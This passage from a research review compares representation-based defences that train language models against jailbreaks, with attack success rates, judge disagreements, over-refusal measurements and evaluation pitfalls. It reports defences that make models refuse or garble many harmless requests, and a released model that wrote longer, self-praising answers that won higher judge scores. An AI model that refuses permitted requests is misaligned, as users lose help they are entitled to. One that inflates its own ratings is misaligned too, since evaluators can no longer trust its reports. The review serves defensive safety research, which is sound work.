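On all three models, projection adds between one and just over two points more than the contrastive loss does. On the Llama models, each component alone adds three points or less, but together they add more than five, which is more than the sum of their separate gains. On Gemma, the combined gain of 9.7 points is less than the sum of the separate gains on that model. The training used one fixed random seed, so differences of about a point may be noise.

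GOAL gave safe responses to 96% or 97% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench on all three models, within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning. It also helped with prompts from sources outside the training data. On Llama 2 7B, compliance on OKTest was 97.0% with GOAL, compared with 92.3% with ordinary fine-tuning and about 94% with either component of GOAL alone.

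## Class imbalance

Correct labels and good coverage are not enough if one class far outnumbers the other. Supervised contrastive loss compares every item in a batch with every other item, so the mix of classes determines what most of the comparisons are about. If the smaller class (the minority) makes up a share p of the batch, the pairs divide roughly like this:

$$\underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{both majority}} + \underbrace{2p(1-p)}_{\text{mixed}} + \underbrace{p^2}_{\text{both minority}} = 1$$

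If two classes are the same size, half of all random pairs contain one example from each class. When the minority class makes up only 1% of the data, about 98% of pairs come entirely from the majority class, 2% are mixed, and one in 10,000 comes entirely from the minority class.

The loss averages over each anchor's positives, so extra positives don't strengthen the total pull on an anchor. What changes is the reward for keeping the classes apart. If all N items in a batch share one point, every anchor has a loss of about log N. If each class instead gathers at its own point, far from the other, the negatives add almost nothing to the denominator, and an anchor whose class makes up a share q of the batch has a loss of about log(qN). Separating the classes therefore lowers its loss by log(1/q):

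| Minority share | Saving per majority anchor | Saving per minority anchor | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.20 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.06 |

When the minority class makes up 1% of the data, moving a majority item away from it barely reduces that item's loss. Moving a minority item away from the majority would reduce its loss a lot, but there are too few minority items to affect the average much.

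### Two classes of photographs

Mildenberger, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *A Tale of Two Classes*, tested supervised contrastive loss on data with one common and one rare class. They built three datasets from wildlife photographs: oaks versus an order of flowering plants, bees versus wasps, and hoofed animals versus carnivores. They varied the rare class's share while keeping the total number of photographs constant. After training, they froze each network, fitted a linear classifier to its embeddings using a small balanced sample, and tested the classifier on balanced data, where guessing scores 50%.

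The table compares the contrastive loss with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which they weighted to make up for the rarity of the minority. The last two columns are their proposed remedies. All scores are percentages:

| Dataset | Minority share | Cross-entropy | Supervised contrastive | Supervised Minority | Supervised Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 50% | 81.1 | 93.7 | – | 95.1 |
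| Plants | 5% | 61.4 | 56.2 | 89.8 | 88.7 |
| Plants | 1% | 60.1 | 54.4 | 85.4 | 83.4 |
| Insects | 50% | 82.4 | 93.3 | – | 93.0 |
| Insects | 5% | 63.4 | 62.6 | 82.8 | 81.2 |
| Insects | 1% | 62.8 | 56.4 | 78.8 | 73.7 |
| Animals | 50% | 70.7 | 80.8 | – | 82.9 |
| Animals | 5% | 61.9 | 54.4 | 77.9 | 79.2 |
| Animals | 1% | 57.3 | 56.9 | 75.3 | 73.0 |

When the classes are equal in size, the contrastive loss scores at least 10 points higher than cross-entropy and exceeds 90% on plants and insects. When the minority class makes up only 5% or 1% of the data, the contrastive loss always scores lower than cross-entropy, mostly between 54% and 57%.

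In the paper's main text, the contrastive loss falls behind the other loss when the minority class drops below around 20% of the data, but the supplement puts this crossover between 10% and 7.5%. Results on four medical datasets fit the lower figure better. Each score is the chance, in per cent, that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The contrastive loss won by 84.8 to 79.8 on X-rays of which 21% showed fractures, and lost by 61.9 to 72.4 on heart scans of which 4% came from patients with infarctions. It drew level on breast ultrasounds, with a minority of 37%, and won narrowly on chest X-rays for pneumonia, with a minority of 35%.

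Standard measurements did not reveal the collapse. The distance between two altered copies of an image was close to zero, as was the distance between members of a class. These are normally good signs, but they also occur when a network maps everything to one point. Mildenberger and colleagues introduced two measures that also depend on the other embeddings. Sample alignment accuracy is the share of images whose altered copy is closer to them than any other image is, and it fell to 0. Class alignment consistency is the share of the nearest 5% of embeddings around each item that belong to the item's class. It fell to about 50%, which means the neighbourhoods were thoroughly mixed. Across all datasets and methods, this second measure accounted for 69% of the variation in accuracy, while the older ones accounted for almost none. It requires only labels and distances, so researchers could also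 apply it to a language model's hidden states.

### What the proof explains

The paper's proof starts from an untrained network, which gives all images nearly the same vector. The reported average cosine similarity between two images was above 0.99. The proof then shows that the upper limit on an anchor's gradient shrinks as the share of positives in the batch grows. With a minority class of 1%, the limit for a majority image is less than a tenth of what it is with equal classes, so the vectors for most images barely change.

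This explains why a network that starts out collapsed stays collapsed, but it doesn't show that a healthy network would collapse. In the same measurements, a network already trained on ImageNet gave different photographs an average similarity of only 0.09, so the proof's starting assumption fails there. Safety training also starts with a trained network. The image networks used plain gradient descent with momentum, which takes small steps when gradients are small, while the triplet defence uses Adam, which largely corrects for gradient size.

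### Weakening the majority's pull

Supervised Minority, the simpler remedy, uses class labels only for the minority class. The loss still pulls minority images together, but it pulls each majority image only toward its one positive, an altered copy of itself, and pushes it away from all other images. Most pairs of majority images are therefore false negatives by design, but here they help more than they hurt because they stop the majority class from collapsing to a point.

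Supervised Prototypes places two fixed points at opposite ends of the embedding sphere, one for each class. Each point attracts images of its class only while their cosine similarity to it is at most 0.5. Above 0.5, an image is again pulled only toward its own altered copy.

On the imbalanced wildlife data, the two remedies beat the ordinary contrastive loss by 16 to 34 points. On the heart scans, they raised the score from 61.9 to about 78. Neither remedy is clearly better than the other. On the fracture X-rays, Supervised Minority scored lower than the ordinary loss (82.3 against 84.8).

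Much of the gain seems to come from weakening the majority class's pull. An earlier method that gives each anchor only three positives from its class reached 87.6% on plants with a 5% minority. Larger batches normally help contrastive training but made results worse here, which Mildenberger and colleagues attribute to the extra positives.

### Does safety training meet the condition?

The triplet defence avoids class imbalance because Simko and colleagues used equal numbers of harmful and harmless samples, both overall and in each batch. AnchorRep's training data is imbalanced, at least nominally, since only 30 of its 730 texts (4%) are harmful. In the wildlife experiments, a minority class of 5% was enough to cause collapse. Yet AnchorRep works, and when Wertheizer and colleagues retrained it on other, non-overlapping sets of 30 harmful prompts, the attack success rates were equivalent.

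The likely reason is that most safety losses don't compare texts with one another. In a batch of 2 harmful and 198 harmless texts, supervised contrastive loss would form 19,900 pairs, of which 19,503 are harmless, 396 are mixed and one is harmful. Circuit breakers would form only 200, pairing each text's representation with the frozen model's representation of the same text. Zou and colleagues also sample the two kinds of text separately. If the retain term is an average, adding harmless texts makes it less noisy but no stronger, so the balance depends on the weights of the push and retain terms rather than the number of texts of each kind.

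Class sizes matter when a single loss term averages over both harmful and harmless prompts. AnchorRep's retain term does this and gives harmless prompts extra weight, so the 30 harmful prompts account for less than 1% of the total weight. This imbalance is useful because the term is meant to keep the model's states on harmless prompts from changing. The refusal term averages over harmful prompts alone, so the 700 harmless prompts don't dilute it.

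A few terms do compare different texts, and these could suffer from imbalance:

- The triplet defence's batch average contains no harmless texts, but it needs several harmful ones. With only one, the average is that text's own state and the pull disappears. If training drew batches of 16 at random from data that was 1% harmful, 85% of the batches would contain no harmful text at all.
- AnchorRep's CKA term for Mistral includes the 500 harmless passages. If all 530 texts entered one table, pairs of harmful prompts would fill 0.3% of it. Training still lowered the CKA for harmful prompts and left it almost unchanged for harmless ones, so the imbalance didn't block the intended effect.
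- A contrastive loss that draws comparisons from a store of past states would mostly see the commoner class if both shared one store. Chen and colleagues avoid this in GOAL by keeping a separate store for each class.

RepBend and the triplet defence also resemble Supervised Minority in that they draw harmful texts together but not harmless ones. If harmful texts were the minority, this would be much the same method that fixed the image networks.

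### The ratio itself is untested

No published study seems to have varied the ratio of harmful to harmless texts in safety representation training while keeping their content the same. *INSEP* (2026) comes closest. It defends open models against abliteration, an attack that removes the direction associated with refusal from a model's hidden states. An ablation study compared harmful pools of 1,627, 5,056 and 50,050 prompts, combined with different harmless pools. The best results came from combining the smaller harmful pools with about 52,000 ordinary instructions. But the largest harmful pool came from a different dataset, so the comparison changed the content of the prompts as well as their number.

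*Safety Anchor* (2026) varied the share of harmful examples in the data customers use to fine-tune a model, not in the training data for the paper's own defence. As that share rose from 5% to 30%, the harmfulness score of Qwen2.5 7B stayed between 5.4 and 6.5 with the defence, which relies on just eight harmful prompts.

A small experiment could test this directly. Researchers could train the triplet defence on 20,000 texts and lower the harmful share from 50% to 1%, once with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts in every batch and once with random batches. If the defence got worse only with random batches, the cause would be the number of harmful texts per batch. If it got worse with both, it would probably need more varied harmful examples.

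### Imbalance among kinds of harm

Some kinds of harm are much more common in training data than others, so an average over harmful texts lies close to the most common kind. Suppose a batch has nine texts about hacking, with states near 0 on some axis, and one about poisons, with a state at 10. The average is about 1, so the triplet defence would pull the hacking states about 1 unit toward it and the poison state about 9. Circuit breakers don't use such an average, but their training still includes fewer examples of the rare kind.

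Zou and colleagues tested an extreme version of this imbalance. They divided their harmful training data into six categories, trained a separate circuit-breaker model on each, and attacked every model with requests from all six. With Llama 3 8B, each model best resisted requests from the category it was trained on. Training on a broad category, such as harmful and illegal activities, gave better protection against requests from other categories than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. With Mistral 7B, resistance depended less on whether the training and test categories matched.

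So protection spreads between categories, but unevenly. The experiment removes five categories completely, so it can't show how many examples of a rare harm are enough. A broad category may also simply contain more examples. AnchorRep protected against categories absent from its 30 harmful prompts, which suggests that some defences need few or no examples of each kind.

One might try to protect rare kinds of harm by giving each its own region of the space. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, tried something similar with a detector. They fine-tuned a sentence encoder, a small network that turns a text into one vector, and left the chatbot itself alone. Their contrastive loss makes pairs from the same class (harmful or harmless) more similar than mixed pairs:

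$$L = \log\Big(1+\sum_{p}\sum_{n}\exp\big(\lambda\,(s_n-s_p)\big)\Big)$$

Here s_p and s_n are the cosine similarities of a same-class pair and a mixed-class pair, and λ sets how steeply the loss changes with the difference between them. The detector groups each class into 4 to 12 clusters and gives a new text the label of the nearest cluster centre. This fine-tuning raised accuracy by 9 to 18 points on four datasets.

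In a further stage, Qiu and Li treated the harmful clusters as separate classes and pushed them apart. The clusters became more distinct from one another, but harmful texts became less distinct from harmless ones. Accuracy on WildGuardMix fell from 94.1% to 91.2% after five rounds. Separating kinds of harm apparently reduced the separation between harmful and harmless texts that the detector needed, although Qiu and Li didn't report separate results for rare kinds of harm.

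### Balanced training, rare harm

The detector's test data was 53% harmful for WildGuardMix, 52% for WildJailbreak, 55% for BeaverTails and 63% for TomGibbs, a set of conversations that spread an attack over several messages. For TomGibbs, Qiu and Li also discarded training examples to make the classes equal in size. Balanced classes suit a loss that compares pairs, but most people who use a chatbot aren't asking for anything harmful, so a model or detector trained this way receives a much smaller share of harmful requests in use.

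Here is a hypothetical example. Suppose a service receives a million requests and one in a thousand is harmful. On WildGuardMix, the detector missed 6.6% of harmful prompts and flagged 5.0% of harmless ones. At those rates:

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 934 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 50,150 |

Fewer than 2% of the flagged requests would be harmful, compared with 95% in the test. The share falls because there are far more harmless requests to flag by mistake, although the detector tells the two classes apart as well as it did in the test.

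Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector in both settings. On TomGibbs, a competing classifier flagged every conversation as harmful and scored 63.4%, because that share of the test conversations was harmful. In the hypothetical service, the same classifier would score 0.1%, while a detector that flagged nothing would score 99.9%.

A service could require a higher score before it flags a request. Qiu and Li chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on their validation data and tried none above 0.9. If a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance that a request was harmful in balanced data, the same score would mean less than a 1% chance when one request in a thousand is harmful. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but let more harmful requests through, so the right setting depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

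The example probably overstates false alarms, because safety datasets contain unusually many harmless texts that look dangerous. In TomGibbs, about half of the harmless conversations used harmful-sounding words. When the detector read the whole conversation so far, it flagged 45% of these and none of the 168 other harmless conversations. If such conversations are rare in practice, the overall rate of false alarms would be much lower than in the test. But error rates can rise sharply on unfamiliar data. The detector trained on WildGuardMix flagged 43% of the harmless texts in BeaverTails.

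The same arithmetic applies to training that changes the model itself. Zou and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B 500 harmless requests from real conversations. The original model refused 2.2% of them, and circuit breakers raised this to 6.2%, or 20 more requests. To count the circuit-breaker model's refusals, they also used a measure of how improbable the text was, so that count probably includes some garbled answers. On harmful requests without a jailbreak, circuit breakers lowered the rate of harmful answers from 12.4% to 1.2%.

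At the hypothetical service, that would mean about 40,000 more refusals and 112 fewer harmful answers, or roughly 360 refusals for each harmful answer prevented. If every harmful request came with a jailbreak of average strength, it would be closer to 120. This could still be worthwhile if the harmful answers are dangerous enough, since a refused user can often rephrase the question. But a balanced test would show far fewer refusals per harmful answer prevented, and changing the training ratio wouldn't necessarily reduce the number at the service. Someone who wants fewer needless refusals can adjust the weights of the push and retain terms directly, or add borderline prompts to the retain set.

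## Whether comparisons between methods can be trusted

Estimates of how many needless refusals a defence causes depend partly on who runs the test. On Llama 3 8B, three teams found that circuit breakers add 4, 9 and 28 refusals per hundred harmless prompts, and a fourth found fewer refusals but mostly garbled answers. Some of this disagreement comes from how the teams ran their tests, so test differences may also affect how methods rank, as they did earlier in metric learning.

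### Old losses under equal conditions

*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that papers on new losses had greatly overstated their gains over the contrastive and triplet losses. One reason was that some papers compared methods built on different networks. Researchers usually start from a network already trained on ImageNet, and the choice of network affects accuracy. On a set of bird photographs, before any metric learning, the nearest neighbour showed the right species for 41.1% of queries with GoogleNet and 48.7% with ResNet50. A widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50, compared its results with those of methods built on GoogleNet, and claimed a huge gain.

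Other differences were harder to spot. Some researchers used larger embeddings or cropped their training images in more varied ways than their papers described. The code for one 2019 paper froze part of the network during training, which the paper didn't mention. According to a comment in the code, this added 2 points on the bird photographs.

The old losses were also poorly implemented. Many of their low scores seem to come from 2016 code that used only N/2 pairs or N/3 triplets from a batch of N images. In a batch of 32 images, four from each of eight classes, that is 16 of 496 pairs or about 10 of 2,688 triplets. The code also set the triplet margin to 1, although the best value is usually around 0.1. Most later papers repeated the low scores instead of rerunning the old losses.

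Finally, most researchers had no validation set. They checked accuracy on the test data during training and reported the best value, so they were partly fitting their methods to that data.

Musgrave and colleagues reran 13 losses published between 2006 and 2019. They used the same pretrained network, embedding size, batch size and cropping for all of them. For each loss, an automated search tried 50 combinations of settings and scored them on classes held out from training. The team then trained with the best settings ten times and tested on classes that had played no part in the search. The table gives the percentage of queries whose nearest neighbour belonged to the right class:

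| Loss | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| No metric learning | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive (2006) | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet (2006) | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| InfoNCE (2016) | 66.6 | 81.0 | 74.2 |
| Margin-based (2017) | 63.6 | 81.2 | 71.0 |
| CosFace (2018) | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace (2019) | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |

CosFace and ArcFace come from face verification and train the network to classify images. CosFace had the highest score on cars and ArcFace on products, but the contrastive loss from 2006 had the highest score on birds. CosFace beat the contrastive loss by 3.7 points on cars, and ArcFace beat it by 3.1 on products. These are relative gains of less than 5%, whereas many papers had claimed more than 100%. The gains are well outside the confidence intervals, though, so the field had made some progress.

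A nearest-neighbour score can hide differences between methods, because it depends only on whether the first result is right. Musgrave and colleagues also used a stricter score that includes later results. On cars, the stricter score was 24.9% for the contrastive loss and 28.1% for the best loss. On birds, the two losses scored almost the same.

Wu and colleagues found the margin-based loss at least 11 points better than the contrastive loss on product photographs, but Musgrave and colleagues found it 2 points worse on the same photographs. The two experiments aren't equivalent, since Wu and colleagues trained from scratch and Musgrave and colleagues left out the distance-weighted selection that is part of the method. Still, the advantage disappeared under other conditions, so it didn't come from the loss alone.

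These results also weaken one reason for the triplet defence. Simko and colleagues chose a triplet loss partly because it and InfoNCE were considered more effective than the 2006 loss and had largely replaced it. Under equal conditions, the triplet loss did worse than the 2006 loss on all three datasets, although results on image search may not predict which loss works best for safety.

According to Musgrave and colleagues, two other teams, led by Fehervari and by Roth, made fairer comparisons at about the same time, but neither dealt with the problem of tuning on test data.

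### Two judges

Image search results can be checked against labels, but safety researchers usually rely on another language model to decide whether an answer is harmful, and these judges can disagree widely. When Simko and colleagues attacked the input vectors of a Llama 3 8B model they had defended with a triplet loss, HarmBench's classifier rated the attack successful on 27 of 41 requests (65.9%), while StrongREJECT rated it successful on 5 (12.2%).

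Simko and colleagues suspect that HarmBench's classifier misjudges some answers because of their opening words. This is plausible because the attack is designed only to make the model start its answer compliantly. If the defence takes effect after that, the answer opens like a harmful one and then turns into nonsense, which can lower its graded score on StrongREJECT.

Wertheizer and colleagues tested several judges on 500 answers, of which 200 were harmful, 200 were harmless and 100 were garbled text produced under attack. HarmBench's classifier flagged 13% of the garbled answers as harmful. WildGuard, which they use in their own tests, flagged 71%.

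At a rate of 13%, pure gibberish would account for about 5 false successes in 41 requests, but the two judges differ by 22. Most of the disputed answers were probably not pure gibberish, which fits with answers that open with readable harmful content and then turn to nonsense. StrongREJECT may also have missed some harmful answers, but it was not among the judges in this test. The lower figure isn't necessarily right, because an answer that gives three correct steps before it breaks down can still be dangerous.

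Wertheizer and colleagues first run each answer through simple filters to keep gibberish from reaching WildGuard. With the filters, the procedure flagged none of the 100 garbled answers. This was almost guaranteed, because they had picked those answers using the same detector and confidence threshold as the filters.

The procedure still counts some gibberish as successful attacks. It counted 58 successes in 2,000 attacks on the researchers' retrained circuit breakers for Llama. The researchers read those 58 answers and found that 52 were gibberish. They also found a few harmful answers that the procedure had missed, which brought the total of successful attacks to about 10, or 0.5%. The paper's main results nevertheless give 0% for this model.

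### Six settings for one attack

Simko and colleagues ran their embedding attack on Llama 3 8B with six settings that differ in step size, starting text and stopping point. These are the success rates according to StrongREJECT, in per cent. One request out of 41 is 2.4 points:

| Defence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Any of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 27 | 68 | 71 | 24 | 73 | 90 |
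| Circuit breakers | 12 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 0 | 29 |
| RepBend | 2 | 10 | 20 | 12 | 5 | 2 | 39 |
| Triplet | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Triplet with adversarial examples | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

With the first setting, five attacks succeeded against circuit breakers and one against RepBend. With the third, one succeeded against circuit breakers and eight against RepBend. A team that tried only one of these settings could have found either defence clearly better, depending on which setting it chose.

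Different settings also succeed on different requests. No single setting got more than 5 harmful answers from the model trained with circuit breakers, but 12 requests succeeded with at least one of the six settings. A seventh might add more, so even the last column is only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. Later evaluation found that circuit breakers are less robust than Zou and colleagues originally claimed.

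The triplet defence does well across the settings, though not quite as well as Simko and colleagues claim. They give 2% as the worst case for the version with adversarial examples, but their setting-by-setting results show 5%. The version without those examples reached 10%.

The results are less favourable under HarmBench's classifier. The attack success rate ranged from 17% to 32% for the triplet defence, from 10% to 41% with adversarial examples and from 2% to 37% for RepBend. All three averaged about 24%.

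### Four measurements of circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues reported that circuit breakers barely reduced Llama 3 8B's usefulness. Its MT-Bench score fell from 8.05 to 8.00, and it refused few harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Lu and colleagues, who developed X-Boundary, found far more refusals, and the AnchorRep team found mostly garbled text. Zhang and colleagues made a fourth measurement.

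The last column of the table compares them on one scale. It shows the net loss of answered prompts, as a share of those the original model answered:

| Team | Harmless prompts | Refused before | Refused after | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | WildChat | 2.2% | 6.2% | 4% |
| Lu and colleagues | OR-Bench | 8.0% | 36.0% | 30% |
| Zhang and colleagues | OR-Bench Hard | 65.2% | 74.2% | 26% |
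| Wertheizer and colleagues | OR-Bench Hard | 66.0% | 17.4% | 84% |

The figure of 84% counts the 77.1% of answers that were garbled as lost and assumes that none of them also counted as refusals.

The first figure is much lower than the others because of the choice of prompts. People in ordinary conversations rarely ask for anything that sounds dangerous, whereas OR-Bench consists of prompts that do. Circuit breakers can therefore leave ordinary conversations almost unaffected and still spoil many answers to OR-Bench prompts. Lu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues have close results on the common scale, although they report 28 and 9 extra refusals per hundred prompts. The second number is lower because the original model had already refused most of the hard prompts, so fewer answers could turn into refusals.

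The last two teams used the same hard test, and their results for the undefended model are within a point of each other, so neither the prompts nor the original model can explain the gap between them. Part of the gap may come from how the teams counted garbled answers, which are neither refusals nor useful replies but which a refusal detector can put in either group. If Zhang and colleagues' detector counted garbled text as a refusal, the comparable figure for Wertheizer and colleagues would be 94.5%, still well above 74.2%. The two would match only if nearly all the refusals in the AnchorRep tests were garbled as well.

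The models probably differed too, because the teams trained on different texts, and Wertheizer and colleagues applied the loss to different layers.

The released Mistral model garbled more than the retrained one, so retraining does not explain garbling in general. But the 77.1% figure comes from a retrained Llama model and may not hold for the released version.

### A better score for a worse answer

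Even the small loss in ability depends on which version of the model is tested and which judge scores it. Wertheizer and colleagues reported MT-Bench scores of 6.44 for the original Llama model, 7.20 for the released circuit-breaker model and 6.24 for their retrained one. By these scores, the released defence seems to have improved the model's conversation.

The released circuit-breaker model scored higher than the original because it often failed to stop. In 75% of its answers, it invented further turns of the conversation, and its first answers were 58% longer on average. The judge, another copy of Llama 3 8B, scored the extra length as thoroughness. In one coding task, both models wrote the same code, but the original got 5 out of 10 and the circuit-breaker model, which then praised its own answer, got 9.

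Wertheizer and colleagues trace the fault to the released model's settings, which replace the usual end-of-turn marker with a different one. The retrained model keeps the usual marker and did not show the fault. The fault is unrelated to the loss on hidden states, but it would distort any comparison that used the released model and a judge that favours long answers.

### The triplet defence on Mistral

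Simko and colleagues found that the triplet defence left Mistral 7B's MMLU score unchanged, but the version that Wertheizer and colleagues retrained lost 32 points. The two teams' scores for the undefended model are close (59.0% and 57.8%), so the way they ran MMLU can't explain the gap, and the two defended models must be very different.

Both teams trained for 1,100 steps with the same batch size, learning rate and weights for the main terms. Their data differed, and so did the margins, which were 500 and 1,500 in the original and 2 and 3 in the retrained version. Smaller margins are not necessarily gentler. With them, training stops pushing on harmful states sooner, but in the benign triplet it also stops pulling harmless states back to their old positions sooner.

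Suppose a harmless state has drifted 40 from its old position and is 50 from the harmful average. With a margin of 500, its loss is 40 − 50 + 500 = 490, and training keeps pulling it back. With a margin of 2 or 3, the sum is negative, so the loss is zero and this term does nothing about the drift. The only remaining protection is the part of training that preserves the model's next-token predictions on harmless text.

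That could explain much of the damage, but nobody has tested it by changing the margins alone. It can't be the whole explanation, because the retrained Llama model had the same small margins and lost only 2.7 points on MMLU.

On Llama, the two teams' findings are easier to reconcile. Simko and colleagues found almost no loss in mathematics or general knowledge, while Wertheizer and colleagues found that the model garbled 28.4% of its answers to borderline prompts. Both findings could be true of a single model, because school mathematics contains nothing that resembles a harmful request. Simko and colleagues warn that a defended model may become incoherent if it mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one. Running their trained models on OR-Bench Hard would show how often that happens.

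### Measuring movement instead of answers

No set of attacks covers every form a harmful request can take. Simko and colleagues therefore propose a test that requires neither an attack nor a judge. They took 159 harmful requests with answers, made five randomly capitalised versions of each, and translated each into French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Ukrainian. Then they measured how far defence training had moved the hidden states for each text:

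$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\,\min_{a}\,\frac{d(h'_a,\,h_a)}{d(h'_i,\,h_i)}$$

Here i is a plain request, a is one of its altered versions, and h and h′ are the hidden states before and after training. If training moves the hidden state of the plain request by 10, the French version by 9 and the Ukrainian version by 6, the ratios are 0.9 and 0.6, and the score is the lower ratio, 0.6. A score near 1 means that the defence moves every altered version about as far as the original.

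In Euclidean distance, circuit breakers scored 0.63, RepBend 0.70 and both versions of the triplet defence 0.80. Circuit breakers did worst on random capitals, with an average ratio of 0.76, and the triplet defence did worst on Ukrainian, with 0.89.

A high score is weak evidence of safety. If training added the same vector to every hidden state, the score would be exactly 1, but harmless text would move just as far. The test includes no harmless text, so a defence that moves everything can score as well as one that recognises harm in any language. Since the score is a ratio, it also doesn't show whether the movement is large enough to stop a harmful answer. The translations came from a jailbroken Llama 3 8B, so a low score could reflect a poor translation that is no longer harmful.

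Circuit breakers have the lowest ratio of the defences compared, but tests of actual answers show that they can block attacks. Zou and colleagues found that attacks in other languages succeeded 3.5% of the time on the Llama model with circuit breakers, down from 19.3% without them. Simko and colleagues give no attack success rates for their altered requests, so it is unclear whether a higher ratio predicts better protection.

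Wertheizer and colleagues evaluated AnchorRep by classifying every answer to 100 harmful requests by hand, in three languages. On Mistral, harmful answers fell from 12 to 2 in Spanish and from 5 to 2 in Chinese. On Llama, which had given few to begin with, they stayed at 3 in Spanish and rose from 5 to 6 in Chinese.

### Tuning, repetition and the choice of models

Several of the faults that Musgrave and colleagues described recur in these comparisons. Simko and colleagues compared models they had trained themselves with released versions of circuit breakers and RepBend, so the models differed in training data as well as loss. They also tested on HarmBench's validation requests, which Zou and colleagues had used to choose the settings for circuit breakers. If that affected the results, it probably favoured circuit breakers.

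Wertheizer and colleagues retrained all the rival methods on the same dataset, which made the comparison more equal. But they developed AnchorRep over about 300 training runs and chose its settings separately for each model, while the rivals mostly used published recipes that other teams had tuned on other data. They also seem to have used OR-Bench and MT-Bench to help choose AnchorRep's settings, and they then report its success on those same tests.

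As a check, they ran AnchorRep on 500 harmless prompts from FalseReject, a test that shares no prompts with the others. Refusals fell on three of the five models, barely changed on a fourth, and rose from 23.6% to 36.4% on the fifth, Vicuna 7B. That 12.8-point rise exceeds the 8-point maximum the team had set for an acceptable increase on OR-Bench.

Training each method several times would show which differences are larger than chance. Wertheizer and colleagues trained AnchorRep with four different sets of harmful prompts, and on Mistral the highest success rate among three groups of attacks ranged from 1% to 5% depending on the set. They report only one trained version of each competing method per model. In their main results for Mistral, transferred attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time against both AnchorRep and circuit breakers, 1.8% against the triplet defence and 1.9% against RepBend.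 These differences are too small to rank the methods.

Most of the comparisons also use the same two models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which date from 2023 and 2024. Wertheizer and colleagues trained AnchorRep on three more models, two of them with 14 billion parameters, but did not retrain the competing methods on them. They expect AnchorRep to work on 70-billion-parameter models but leave testing this to future work. Lu and colleagues trained circuit breakers on the newer Qwen2.5 14B, and needless refusals increased more on it than on any of the three smaller models they tested.
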